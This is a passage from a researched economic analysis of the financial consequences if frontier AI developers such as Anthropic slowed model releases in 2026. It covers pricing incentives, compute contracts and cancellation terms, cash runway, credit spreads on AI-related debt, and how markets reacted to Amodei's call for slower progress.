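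Customers who want something cheap and reliable might be happy to keep last year's Claude, but they might be equally happy with an open model at a fraction of the price. To keep them, Anthropic would have to cut its prices and hope that usage grew enough to make up for it. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI would survive even a 90% price cut if usage keeps growing at its current pace. But customers would then have to use ten times as much to spend the same, and they might not buy all of it from Anthropic.

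Releasing models less often therefore looks most profitable when competitors also slow down, because customers then have less reason to switch and developers have less reason to cut prices.

### The dispute over motives

Some commentators suspect that the companies want a shared slowdown partly because it could raise their profits. Albergotti (2026) makes this claim in the title of *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* and suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. The newspaper El Colombiano reports that some experts think doubts about the return on AI investment are part of why Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei. Mikhailov adds that a slowdown would help the companies look profitable before they go public, and could bring regulation that hurts the cheaper open and Chinese models.

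Thompson makes a more careful version of the argument. He disagrees strongly with Amodei about the danger but believes that Amodei is sincere. He also thinks slower progress would ease several business problems that rapid progress has created for the companies, including models that can do much more than customers currently use them for.

Several facts count against a mainly financial motive for urging slower progress. Investors pay for growth, and slower growth has already lowered Anthropic's valuation. Some investors cut their valuations from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after the company disclosed some financial details in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). AI shares were falling generally at the time, so slower growth may not explain the whole drop. Still, a chief executive who only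 wanted a high price for his shares would have had little reason to call for slower progress two months before selling them.

Anthropic's business plan also depends on fast progress. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on that process, which would restrict the core of his company's strategy.

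Critics can reply that Anthropic wants the limit to apply to everyone. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Refusing to slow down alone fits both explanations, because a company that cared only about safety might do so to keep a less careful rival from taking the lead, and one that cared only about profit would do so to keep its customers.

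Costs that a company accepts alone are better evidence of its motives than costs its rivals share. Anthropic accepted such a cost when it decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks for security reasons. It also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors. The delay is fairly short, so it suggests that Anthropic will give up some money for safety but doesn't show how much.

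### An eight-month example

An invented example shows why it matters so much whether competitors slow down. Suppose a model costs $1.5 billion to train. After the cost of serving customers, it earns $0.5 billion a month while it is current and $0.1 billion a month once a rival has passed it. The developer can release a new model every four months, which keeps it current throughout, or every eight months.

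| Over eight months | Training cost | Earnings from customers | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model every four months | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| One model, and everyone slows | $1.5 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| One model, and a rival releases at month four | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

If everyone slows, the developer keeps the same earnings and saves the $1.5 billion cost of a training run. If a rival releases a better model at month four, the developer still saves that $1.5 billion but loses $0.4 billion a month for four months, or $1.6 billion in total. Slowing alone leaves it $0.1 billion worse off than racing.

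That difference is small, and slightly different assumptions would reverse it. Slowing alone would be more profitable than racing if the overtaken model kept more than 25% of its earnings instead of 20%, if the rival's release came more than about a week later, or if training cost more than $1.6 billion. If the model kept half its earnings, the developer would net $1.5 billion by slowing alone. Judging by Anthropic's third quarter, an immediate 80% fall seems pessimistic for an established company that is only slightly behind. But the example covers only eight months. At the end of that period, a developer that slowed alone has an outdated model and may have to spend heavily to win back customers.

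If the rival captured all of the $0.4 billion a month that the slower developer lost, it would net $2.6 billion by releasing its second model and $2.5 billion by waiting like everyone else. The companies would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where a shared slowdown would make all of them richer but each could earn more by breaking it.

The $2.5 billion from a shared slowdown depends on earnings holding up for eight months, and they might not, because open models trail frontier models by only about four months. If frontier developers stopped advancing and an open model caught up at month four, the developer could lose as much as it would to a frontier rival and again net only $0.9 billion. Open developers learn a lot from frontier models, so they would probably take longer to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. A shared slowdown would still beat racing as long as the model earned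 more than about $0.31 billion a month on average.

The example also assumes that a new model earns no more than the one it replaces. If the second model earned 75% more, racing would also net $2.5 billion, so a shared slowdown would gain the developer nothing. Anthropic's revenue rose by much more than 75% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but some of that growth came from customers finding more uses for AI, and they would probably keep doing so for a while without new models.

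Finally, the developer has to save the $1.5 billion. If it is still paying for the chips and has no other use for them, it nets $1.0 billion in a shared slowdown, the same as from racing, and loses $0.6 billion if it slows alone.

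## What happens to computing capacity already contracted for?

A developer that slows down must keep paying for most of the compute it has ordered, even if it no longer needs that compute. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of such obligations in November 2026, about eleven times its run rate. Anthropic has enough cash to get through a slowdown of a year or two, but a company that bought compute for much faster growth than it achieved could go bankrupt.

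### Why developers buy compute years ahead

Data centres take a long time to build and connect to the grid, so developers can't count on finding compute when they need it. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to exceed supply and to be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic also has to outbid some of the world's largest technology companies, many of which design their own chips.

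Suppliers also want long contracts, because they spend most of the money before they earn any. Epoch AI describes one such arrangement, for the Google-designed chips (TPUs) that Anthropic is leasing. Anthropic commits to a five-year lease. A company that exists only for this deal then borrows money from investors, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic and puts Anthropic's payments towards the interest and debt. Without Anthropic's five-year commitment, investors would have much less reason to lend.

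A developer can lose money by ordering too little computing capacity or too much. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) explains that a developer can't serve its customers if capacity arrives late, and pays for idle computers if customers don't appear. Until the middle of 2026, Anthropic benefited from having ordered too little. Tom's Hardware reported that the company's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But because Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, its bills would keep rising as scheduled even if its growth slowed.

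### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments after the first year therefore average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. The remaining commitments run to 2045.

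The table lists the largest contracts that Anthropic has disclosed. The cancellation terms come mostly from a September draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No; it must pay any shortfall |
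| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Largely, on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No; it must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |

The Google and Amazon contracts set minimum spending. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft, and the Amazon terms are similar. In return, Amazon will supply up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* shows that the Microsoft figure rose from $31.4 billion in the September draft to $44.9 billion by October.

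The SpaceX contracts are the most flexible. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic will now pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expects in December 2026, and lower fees until then, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX can also use the 90-day clause, so Anthropic can't rely on this capacity as much as on the rest.

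These five contracts add up to about $558 billion. Much of the remaining $343 billion is probably rent for data centres, since the total includes commitments that run nine years past the end of the last of these contracts. Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centres, where partners supply land, power and day-to-day operation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Leasing makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud providers that compete with it, but could tie it to particular buildings for up to 20 years.

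Anthropic could avoid some of this spending. Before Anthropic published a total, MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion, which IBTimes UK noted combined firm commitments with possible spending. Anthropic owed at least $417 billion of that whatever happened to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the rest came from contracts that it could cancel or had only planned. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion total in an earlier draft was firm, which is about $414 billion. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts in that draft add up to the same amount. The firm part has probably grown since then, because Anthropic has signed more contracts.

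In addition to the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Most of this is for Google chips that would become available between 2028 and 2031. If Anthropic slowed down, this would probably be the easiest spending to reduce.

Less is public about OpenAI, which has filed for a share offering only confidentially. In 2025 it announced a five-year, $300 billion deal with Oracle and agreements for 6 gigawatts of computing power from AMD and 10 gigawatts from Nvidia, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025). The Oracle deal alone averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI may have changed these plans since, and the announced figures don't show how much it would owe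 if it cancelled.

### Amodei's bankruptcy warning

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold annual growth and its revenue grew only fivefold a year. The company would have ordered its compute long before it knew its sales. Over 18 months, tenfold annual growth multiplies revenue by about 32 and fivefold growth by about 11, so a company that ordered for the faster rate would have nearly three times as much compute as its sales could support.

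Suppose a company commits to spending $100 billion a year on compute because it expects annual revenue of $150 billion, which would leave $50 billion for staff, partner fees and everything else. If growth slows and revenue reaches only $75 billion, the company still owes $100 billion for compute, so it is $25 billion short before paying its staff. A deliberate slowdown could have this effect if customers left for a rival's better model.

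Anthropic is much safer than this company. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz pointed out that this was most of the $141 billion it had ever raised. In November it received about $79.4 billion more from its public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to business partners. Its September holdings and the two share sales total about $237 billion before fees, more than three times the compute payments due in the first year.

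If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $80 billion a year, its run rate in October, and its other operating costs stayed at about $31 billion a year, it would lose about $22 billion in the first year and then about $68 billion a year as more of the contracted capacity arrived. Its cash would last until roughly the end of 2030. If sales instead fell by half at once and nothing else changed, the cash would run out around the middle of 2029. These rough estimates assume that Anthropic orders no more capacity and cancels none, but they suggest that a slowdown of several months would not threaten the company's survival.

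Anthropic's contracts also require much less growth than the tenfold rate in Amodei's warning. The company forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Observer. At that level, a compute bill of $117 billion would take up about 60% of revenue, close to the share in the third quarter of 2026. To reach the forecast from its October run rate, Anthropic would have to grow by roughly 70% a year. That is a hard target for a company that has slowed its research, but it leaves far more room for revenue to fall short than a plan based on tenfold growth.

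Profits could still fall long before the cash runs out. Anthropic has warned that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support. Hindustan Times reported that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected the company to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses.

### Finding other work for the chips

Anthropic can move compute between uses fairly easily because it runs its chips as one shared pool and has built software that distributes work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Switching from training to serving customers would not always be efficient, though. For example, a cluster for large training runs needs very fast connections between its chips, and many customer requests make little use of them. Anthropic also lists failing to direct compute effectively across its workloads as a risk to its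 business.

Serving more customers is the most profitable way to use spare chips, but only if customers are waiting. Customers were waiting in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic rented extra capacity at a premium. The company in the example probably has none waiting. It received half the revenue it expected, so many of the chips it bought to serve customers are already idle, and its research chips would add to the surplus. It would have to raise sales by a third, perhaps by cutting prices, just to cover its compute bill. Anthropic could end up in the same position if it slowed development in 2028, when much of the capacity it has on order will have arrived.

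The company could also give the chips to safety researchers. This would bring in no revenue, so the company would still be $25 billion short, but it would add little cost beyond electricity because the company owes the rent anyway. Fixed contracts therefore make computing power for safety research unusually cheap during a slowdown, as long as the company has no paying use for the chips. A company in danger of bankruptcy would be reluctant to pass up any revenue, so safety research is more likely to benefit at a company with plenty of cash.

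Renting the chips to someone else would bring in money directly. The company in the example could cover its $25 billion shortfall by subletting a third of its capacity at 75% of what it pays, or half its capacity at 50%. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes a similar arrangement, in which the company uses its data centres to train its own model, Grok 5, while renting some of the capacity to Anthropic. But SpaceX controls that capacity, whereas a developer that rents its chips may need the supplier's permission to sublet them.

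Some of the chips that Anthropic is most firmly committed to leasing would also be harder to sublet than most. Anthropic cannot cancel its Broadcom leases, which are for TPUs. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The SpaceX capacity uses Nvidia chips, which would be easier to sublet, but Anthropic can largely cancel those contracts. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so a tenant would probably pay less for them in the fourth year of a lease than in the first.

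The resale price would also depend on who else was slowing down. A developer that slowed alone could probably find customers easily, but the keenest would be the rivals it was worried about, so it would recover its money by helping them train stronger models. If every large developer slowed, they would all try to rent out chips at the same time, and the price would fall.

### Cancelling, renegotiating and delaying

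Anthropic's best option is to cancel the SpaceX contracts. At full capacity they cost about $37 billion a year, and Anthropic could end them on short notice once their initial periods run out in early 2027. A saving of that size would more than cover the example company's $25 billion shortfall. But a developer that cancelled might not get the same capacity back when it wanted to speed up again.

Anthropic would have to renegotiate its firm contracts, and it would have some bargaining power. Amazon and Google each own a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, The Tech Portal reported. That is about as much as Anthropic has promised to pay each of them for compute. Neither would gain much by forcing Anthropic into bankruptcy over a missed spending minimum, and both might accept the same total paid over a longer period. But they also sell their own AI models,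 and Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests.

The Broadcom leases would probably be harder to change, because lenders are counting on the payments. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of the lease payments with notes that Broadcom can convert into shares, instead of cash, UA.News reported. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. A slowdown that reduced Anthropic's sales could therefore make the notes more expensive at the time the company most needed them.

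Delaying delivery would work best for equipment that the supplier has not yet bought or installed. Some of the Broadcom equipment will not arrive until 2027 or later, and in a growing market the supplier might find another customer for it. Shortages of power and chips may delay some projects anyway. But postponing equipment might also hold up some of Anthropic's funding, because Google and AMD tie part of their financing for the company to its lease obligations or to when their equipment goes into service.

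### Why early notice matters

A developer can most easily avoid paying for compute it doesn't need before it signs a contract. Anthropic's purchase commitments, which exclude its leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, Hindustan Times reported. If the company had started planning in January 2026 for a slowdown, it could have avoided some of that $259 billion increase. By September, when Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic had signed most of the new contracts.

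Suppose the company in the example learned 18 months in advance that its growth would slow, and ordered $60 billion a year of compute instead of $100 billion. With revenue of $75 billion, it would have $15 billion left for its other costs instead of being $25 billion short. It might still lose money, but the loss would be much easier to finance.

Giving companies long notice has a serious drawback if it also postpones the slowdown. A company that expected limits on capability research in 18 months would have a strong reason to do as much of that research as possible beforehand. Regulators could avoid this by limiting capability research immediately and announcing at the same time how long the limits would last. The company would then have surplus chips for the first 12 to 18 months, which it could use to serve customers or do safety research, and would know how much capacity to order for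 later years.

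## Would slower development make capital cheaper or dearer?

If every frontier developer slowed down, the big cloud companies would probably borrow more cheaply, because they would have less debt to sell. Firms that depend on developers' future sales would probably pay more, because lenders would be less sure of getting their money back. A developer that slowed alone would do worst, because it would hardly reduce the industry's total borrowing and would give lenders a new reason to doubt its own sales.

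### Who borrows to build AI

A gigawatt of AI computing capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an estimate by Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that The Information quoted in a sponsored article. Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres from their own earnings. But their capital expenditure (capex, or spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets) has been growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, the Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expected the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, Mint reported.

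Their borrowing has grown accordingly. By early December, hyperscalers had sold $279 billion of bonds in 2026, more than 2.5 times as much as in all of 2025, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. In July, forecasters expected the top five to sell only about $175 billion in the whole year, according to Ma's *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (2026), although the two counts may not cover the same companies. Goldman Sachs expects $420 billion in 2027, according to the German article *Tech-Anleihen* (2026).

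Hyperscalers borrow against the earnings of their whole business. Specialised data-centre firms, often called neoclouds, have much less to borrow against. The best known is CoreWeave, which rents out data centres filled with Nvidia chips. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Farrell and Copeland explain in *Weak links start to show in AI borrowing* that CoreWeave's model is risky because it has to pay for buildings and chips before its tenants arrive.

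Developers have too short a record of profits to borrow such sums cheaply themselves. Instead, a company set up for a single project borrows against the rent the developer will pay. Anthropic's Google-designed chips are financed this way, with $34.5 billion of debt. Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, guarantees $30 billion of it up to a limit. The largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, according to Epoch AI.

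On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year. The guarantee is probably worth less than this to Anthropic, because the lenders without it are also repaid last and would want more interest for that reason alone. A developer's rent covers the interest, so a developer with weak credit still pays more, though less than it would without a stronger company backing the loan.

Anthropic pays for the buildings in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, which rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks lenders are still charging for the risk of construction delays and for the limits on Google's promise.

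These guarantees move risk to other companies. In another case, described by Chicago Booth, Nvidia agreed to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. Chicago Booth notes that nobody can measure this kind of support reliably. In *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that such arrangements increase debt and make risks harder to see while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings. Bond investors have noticed some of the risk anyway. Broadcom now pays a larger premium over government rates than four other large chipmakers do, and investors told Reuters that its promise to Anthropic's lenders distinguishes it from the others.

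### Less debt, but more doubt about repayment

The credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on a government bond of the same length. A slowdown would push spreads down by reducing new borrowing and up by making it less certain that AI projects would pay off. When the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default rose, the BIS, a bank owned by the world's central banks, attributed the rise to the amount of new debt and to uncertainty about whether the projects would pay off.

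If developers needed less compute, hyperscalers and neoclouds would build less and sell fewer bonds. Most bond buyers don't want too much of their money in one company or industry, so a borrower that keeps issuing bonds has to offer higher interest rates. In July, JPMorgan's strategists blamed the rise in hyperscalers' spreads on the accelerating pace of new bonds, Ma reported. By September, AI-related companies paid a spread of about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 0.78 points for highly rated companies in general. Several of these AI companies are among the most profitable in the world, so investors probably charged the higher spread more because of how much they were borrowing than because they might not repay it.

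Slower building would also let hyperscalers rely more on their own cash. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) explains that cash from a company's own operations is cheaper than money from outside investors. Hyperscalers began to need outside money in 2026, but they are still close enough to self-funding that a fairly modest spending cut could return some of them to it.

Doubts about repayment have the opposite effect, making capital dearer. A lender to a data centre with one tenant depends on that tenant's sales for years. If the tenant's models stop improving while a rival's get better, the tenant may be unable to pay its rent. The lender could then take over the chips and the building, but in a general slowdown it might struggle to find another tenant.

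Less borrowing would lower costs first for hyperscalers, because they sell the most bonds and few investors doubt that they will repay. Oracle is an exception among the large cloud companies, because its debt is far higher than the cash it generates. Doubts about developers' sales would raise costs first for neoclouds and single-project companies, and then for the developers themselves, through the rent on new leases.

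The tenant's credit already makes a large difference to borrowing costs. Over the three months to early December, the spread on bonds from Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, rose by 0.61 percentage points. For a Galaxy data centre leased to CoreWeave, it rose by 2.90 points, CNA reported. The projects may differ in other ways, but lenders seem far more comfortable relying on rent from Amazon than on rent from CoreWeave.

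A strong company's lenders might welcome a slowdown that its shareholders disliked. Shareholders profit from fast growth, but bondholders receive the same interest however fast the company grows, so they mainly want it to keep enough cash to pay them. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, warned that share prices had run far ahead of prices in the debt market. In November, Dan Taylor of the investment company Man Group said that large technology companies could recover their valuations by spending with more discipline, according to UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely*. But he thought Nvidia and other chipmakers needed the spending to continue.

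A slowdown by one developer would do little to reduce the supply of debt. AI-related borrowers have sold more than $500 billion of debt this year, so even if Anthropic had cancelled its whole $34.5 billion chip deal, the total would have fallen by no more than about 7%. Every borrower, including Anthropic's competitors, would have shared the benefit of that smaller supply. But lenders' extra doubts would be mostly about Anthropic and the companies that depend on the rent it pays.

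### Credit markets from February to December

In February 2026, investors ordered nearly $5 of bonds for every dollar's worth that hyperscalers offered. Oracle received a record $129 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe*. By July, orders for hyperscaler bonds had fallen to less than $2 per dollar offered, while the ratio for highly rated bonds in general had fallen by only about 0.5. That month, Amazon had to add about 0.2 percentage points of interest to its longest bonds to sell a surprise $25 billion offering.

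By June 2026, some weak borrowers were getting better terms, which suggests that lenders worried more about the amount of AI debt than about whether it would be repaid. That month, Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion for a data centre that CoreWeave leases, at a rate of 7%, down from 10% in November 2025 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

In October, borrowing became more expensive for companies with weaker credit. The yield on bonds that CoreWeave had sold in June at 9.675% rose to about 15%, and its shares lost 24%. Borrowers with low credit ratings paid an average of 8.41%, the highest rate in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave had told investors to expect third-quarter net interest costs of $860 million to $940 million and an adjusted operating profit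 of only $200 million to $260 million, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026).

CoreWeave still pays the original interest on its old bonds. The 15% yield is what investors would earn each year, approximately, if they bought the bonds at today's price of about 80 cents on the dollar and CoreWeave repaid them in full. CoreWeave would pay the higher rate only on new bonds, and its chief executive told investors in November that the company would not use the unsecured debt market at current yields and did not need to, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*.

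CoreWeave is turning to its customers for money instead, and expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits from them over three months, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026). When credit is too expensive for a neocloud, a developer may have to pay upfront for compute that it used to pay for monthly. The same article reports that CoreWeave's co-founder Brian Venturo bought $30 million of its bonds. This suggests that he expects the company to repay them, though the purchase is a small bet for someone who has sold more than $1.2 billion of its shares since March 2025.

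CoreWeave's bonds recovered a little after it reported that revenue had risen by 168% in the third quarter, but the recovery was brief. The bonds yielded about 17.5% in early December, and close to 18% on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had stalled. OpenAI accounts for a large part of CoreWeave's future orders, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. The miss is the closest thing in 2026 to a test of how lenders would react to a developer that stopped growing. It is not a very clean test, because OpenAI had not slowed down on purpose and CoreWeave's yield was already almost as high two days earlier.

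The day before that report, CoreWeave had found plenty of lenders for a $4.35 billion loan at about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate. The chips that serve its contract with Meta secure the loan. Lenders would still finance the company fairly cheaply if they could rely on a strong customer and a claim on the equipment.

Spreads rose unevenly over the three months to early December, according to CNA's figures. The last column below gives the extra interest a borrower would owe each year on $40 billion of new debt as a result of each rise.

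| Borrower | Rise in spread | Extra interest per year on $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points | $60 million |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 points | $120 million |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 points | $472 million |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | $712 million |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 points | $2.2 billion |

Doubts about repayment probably did more than the amount of new debt to raise spreads during the autumn. If the amount of new debt had been the main cause, the hyperscalers' spreads should have risen the most, but apart from Oracle's, they hardly moved. The supply of safer AI bonds may also have drawn investors away from CoreWeave's.

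A slowdown might also change the government interest rates to which all these spreads are added. The US government was paying 4.92% on ten-year debt in late November. According to Ma, Citi warned in July that a decline in AI investment could cause a mild recession. In a recession, investors usually accept less interest from governments and demand a larger spread from risky companies, which would widen the gap between the rates paid by a borrower like Amazon and one like CoreWeave.

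### What dearer debt would cost a developer

A project company that borrowed $40 billion to build and equip a one-gigawatt site for a developer would owe $2.8 billion of interest a year at 7%, or $4 billion at 10%. Lenders charged Applied Digital 10% in November 2025 and 7% in June 2026. At the higher rate, the developer would have to pay the extra $1.2 billion a year through its rent.

The rent also has to cover repayment of the loan. If the loan were repaid in five equal yearly instalments of $8 billion, the first year's payment, including interest, would be $10.8 billion at 7% and $12 billion at 10%. Raising the interest rate by three percentage points would make the developer's compute about 11% more expensive in the first year, and the difference would shrink as the company paid off the debt.

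A developer that slowed down and ordered fewer sites would save far more than it lost by paying a higher rate. Five of these sites at 7% would cost it $54 billion in the first year, while four at 10% would cost $48 billion. The higher rate would be a bigger problem for a company that slowed its research but still wanted all five sites, perhaps to serve more customers, because its first-year cost would rise to $60 billion.

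Any benefit from the smaller supply of debt would be modest by comparison. If a general slowdown completely reversed the autumn's rise in the four large cloud companies' spreads, each would save about $60 million a year on $40 billion of new debt. Spreads might fall further, since they had already risen before September. But these companies never paid a very large spread, which limits how much they could save.

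Changes in spreads would mostly affect new debt. The interest rates on the main parts of the loan for Anthropic's chips are already set, so a rise in spreads next year should not raise the rent on those chips. It would affect leases Anthropic signed afterwards, but a company would presumably sign fewer of them during a slowdown.

### How markets reacted in September

Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress on Saturday 12 September, so investors could not trade on it until Monday. Economists test the effect of such news with an event study, in which they compare how far prices move just after the news with how far they would probably have moved without it.

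Shares in companies that supply AI compute fell sharply. Among South Korean memory-chip makers, SK Hynix lost more than 6% and Samsung about 4%, according to 李 in *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶？*. In the US, the Philadelphia index of chip shares fell by more than 4%. Ynet reported that the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius and the chipmakers Micron and AMD were down more than 6% at one point.

Before US trading opened, futures on the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen about 1.5%. Chip shares therefore fell roughly 2.5 percentage points further than technology shares in general. The comparison is crude because the two figures come from different times of day and the Nasdaq 100 includes many chipmakers.

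Investors also had other news to react to. Oil rose 3% amid worries about the Middle East, which Sony economist Takayuki Miyajima said had made investors more cautious. They were also discussing a delay to OpenAI's share listing that same weekend. A few days earlier, a former Anthropic researcher had said that people building these systems believed they could become very dangerous within a few years. Amodei's essay was probably the largest cause of the fall in chip shares, but nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

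The falls don't seem to have started a lasting decline. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) measured the Nasdaq's autumn fall of more than 11% from early October, which suggests the index had steadied by then. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, attributed the October and November selloff to fears that AI companies were earning less than investors had hoped. The shock of the September calls therefore probably faded within about three weeks, though individual companies may have taken longer to recover.

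A small or brief fall could mean that investors thought a slowdown would do little harm, or that they didn't expect one. If they saw a one-in-five chance that developers would slow down, for example, a 4% fall would imply a fall of about 20% once a slowdown was certain. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo, offered a less alarming explanation: chip shares were so expensive that even a possible delay made some investors sell to take their profits.

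These share prices are better evidence of expected chip orders than of the cost of debt. Lenders to the largest cloud companies seem to have reacted very little, since those companies' spreads rose by only about 0.15 points from early September to early December. Spreads for data-centre projects rose much more over the same period, but mainly in October and November.

### Would companies build less?

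Invesco attributed AI companies' growing need for compute mainly to better models and more users. A slowdown would threaten the growth in demand that comes from better models, which could be a large part of the total. Training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If those uses stopped growing, customers would have to use far more capacity to justify the data centres already on order.

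Other analysts expected building to continue. GlobalCapital argued that even if all research stopped, AI use would keep growing and companies would still need more data centres. Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X, thought a slower pace might stretch out the investment cycle and let companies earn money from what they had already built. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, dismissed calls for a slowdown as noise that would hardly affect about $5 trillion of expected AI investment. Gary Tan of Allspring doubted that other companies would slow down at all.

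Invesco expected the scare to pass quickly. Anthropic had not changed its investment plans, and rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chips still pointed to healthy demand. Invesco said it would change its mind if growth in demand for compute slowed.

Events since then support the analysts who expected no immediate cut. Anthropic's reported compute commitments rose from about $520 billion in September to $900.9 billion in November, although part of the increase may come from counting different contracts. Because companies order capacity so far ahead, a slowdown that began now would have little effect on building before 2028. Spending may level off around then anyway. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo said most investors already expected AI capex to slow meaningfully in 2028, and Pantheon Macroeconomics expected hyperscalers' capex to grow more slowly from 2027.

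Lenders care why companies build less. When a developer orders fewer chips, lenders have less debt to absorb. They still get paid if it is cutting research while its sales hold up, but if it is losing customers, they worry about the loans they have already made. The investor Michael Burry suspected that the safety warnings were a cover for growth that was already slowing. If many lenders came to share that suspicion, they might treat even a sincere slowdown as a sign of weak sales and charge higher interest.

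Developers could reduce this risk by showing that they had moved chips from research to paying customers and that those customers were using them. That would be easier for Anthropic, which was renting more chips to meet customer demand in the third quarter, than for OpenAI, whose run rate was about the same in November as in September.

### Selling shares instead

A developer can also raise money by selling shares. It pays no interest on that money and never has to repay it, but existing shareholders end up owning less of the company. If investors value the company at half as much, it has to sell about twice as large a stake to raise the same amount.

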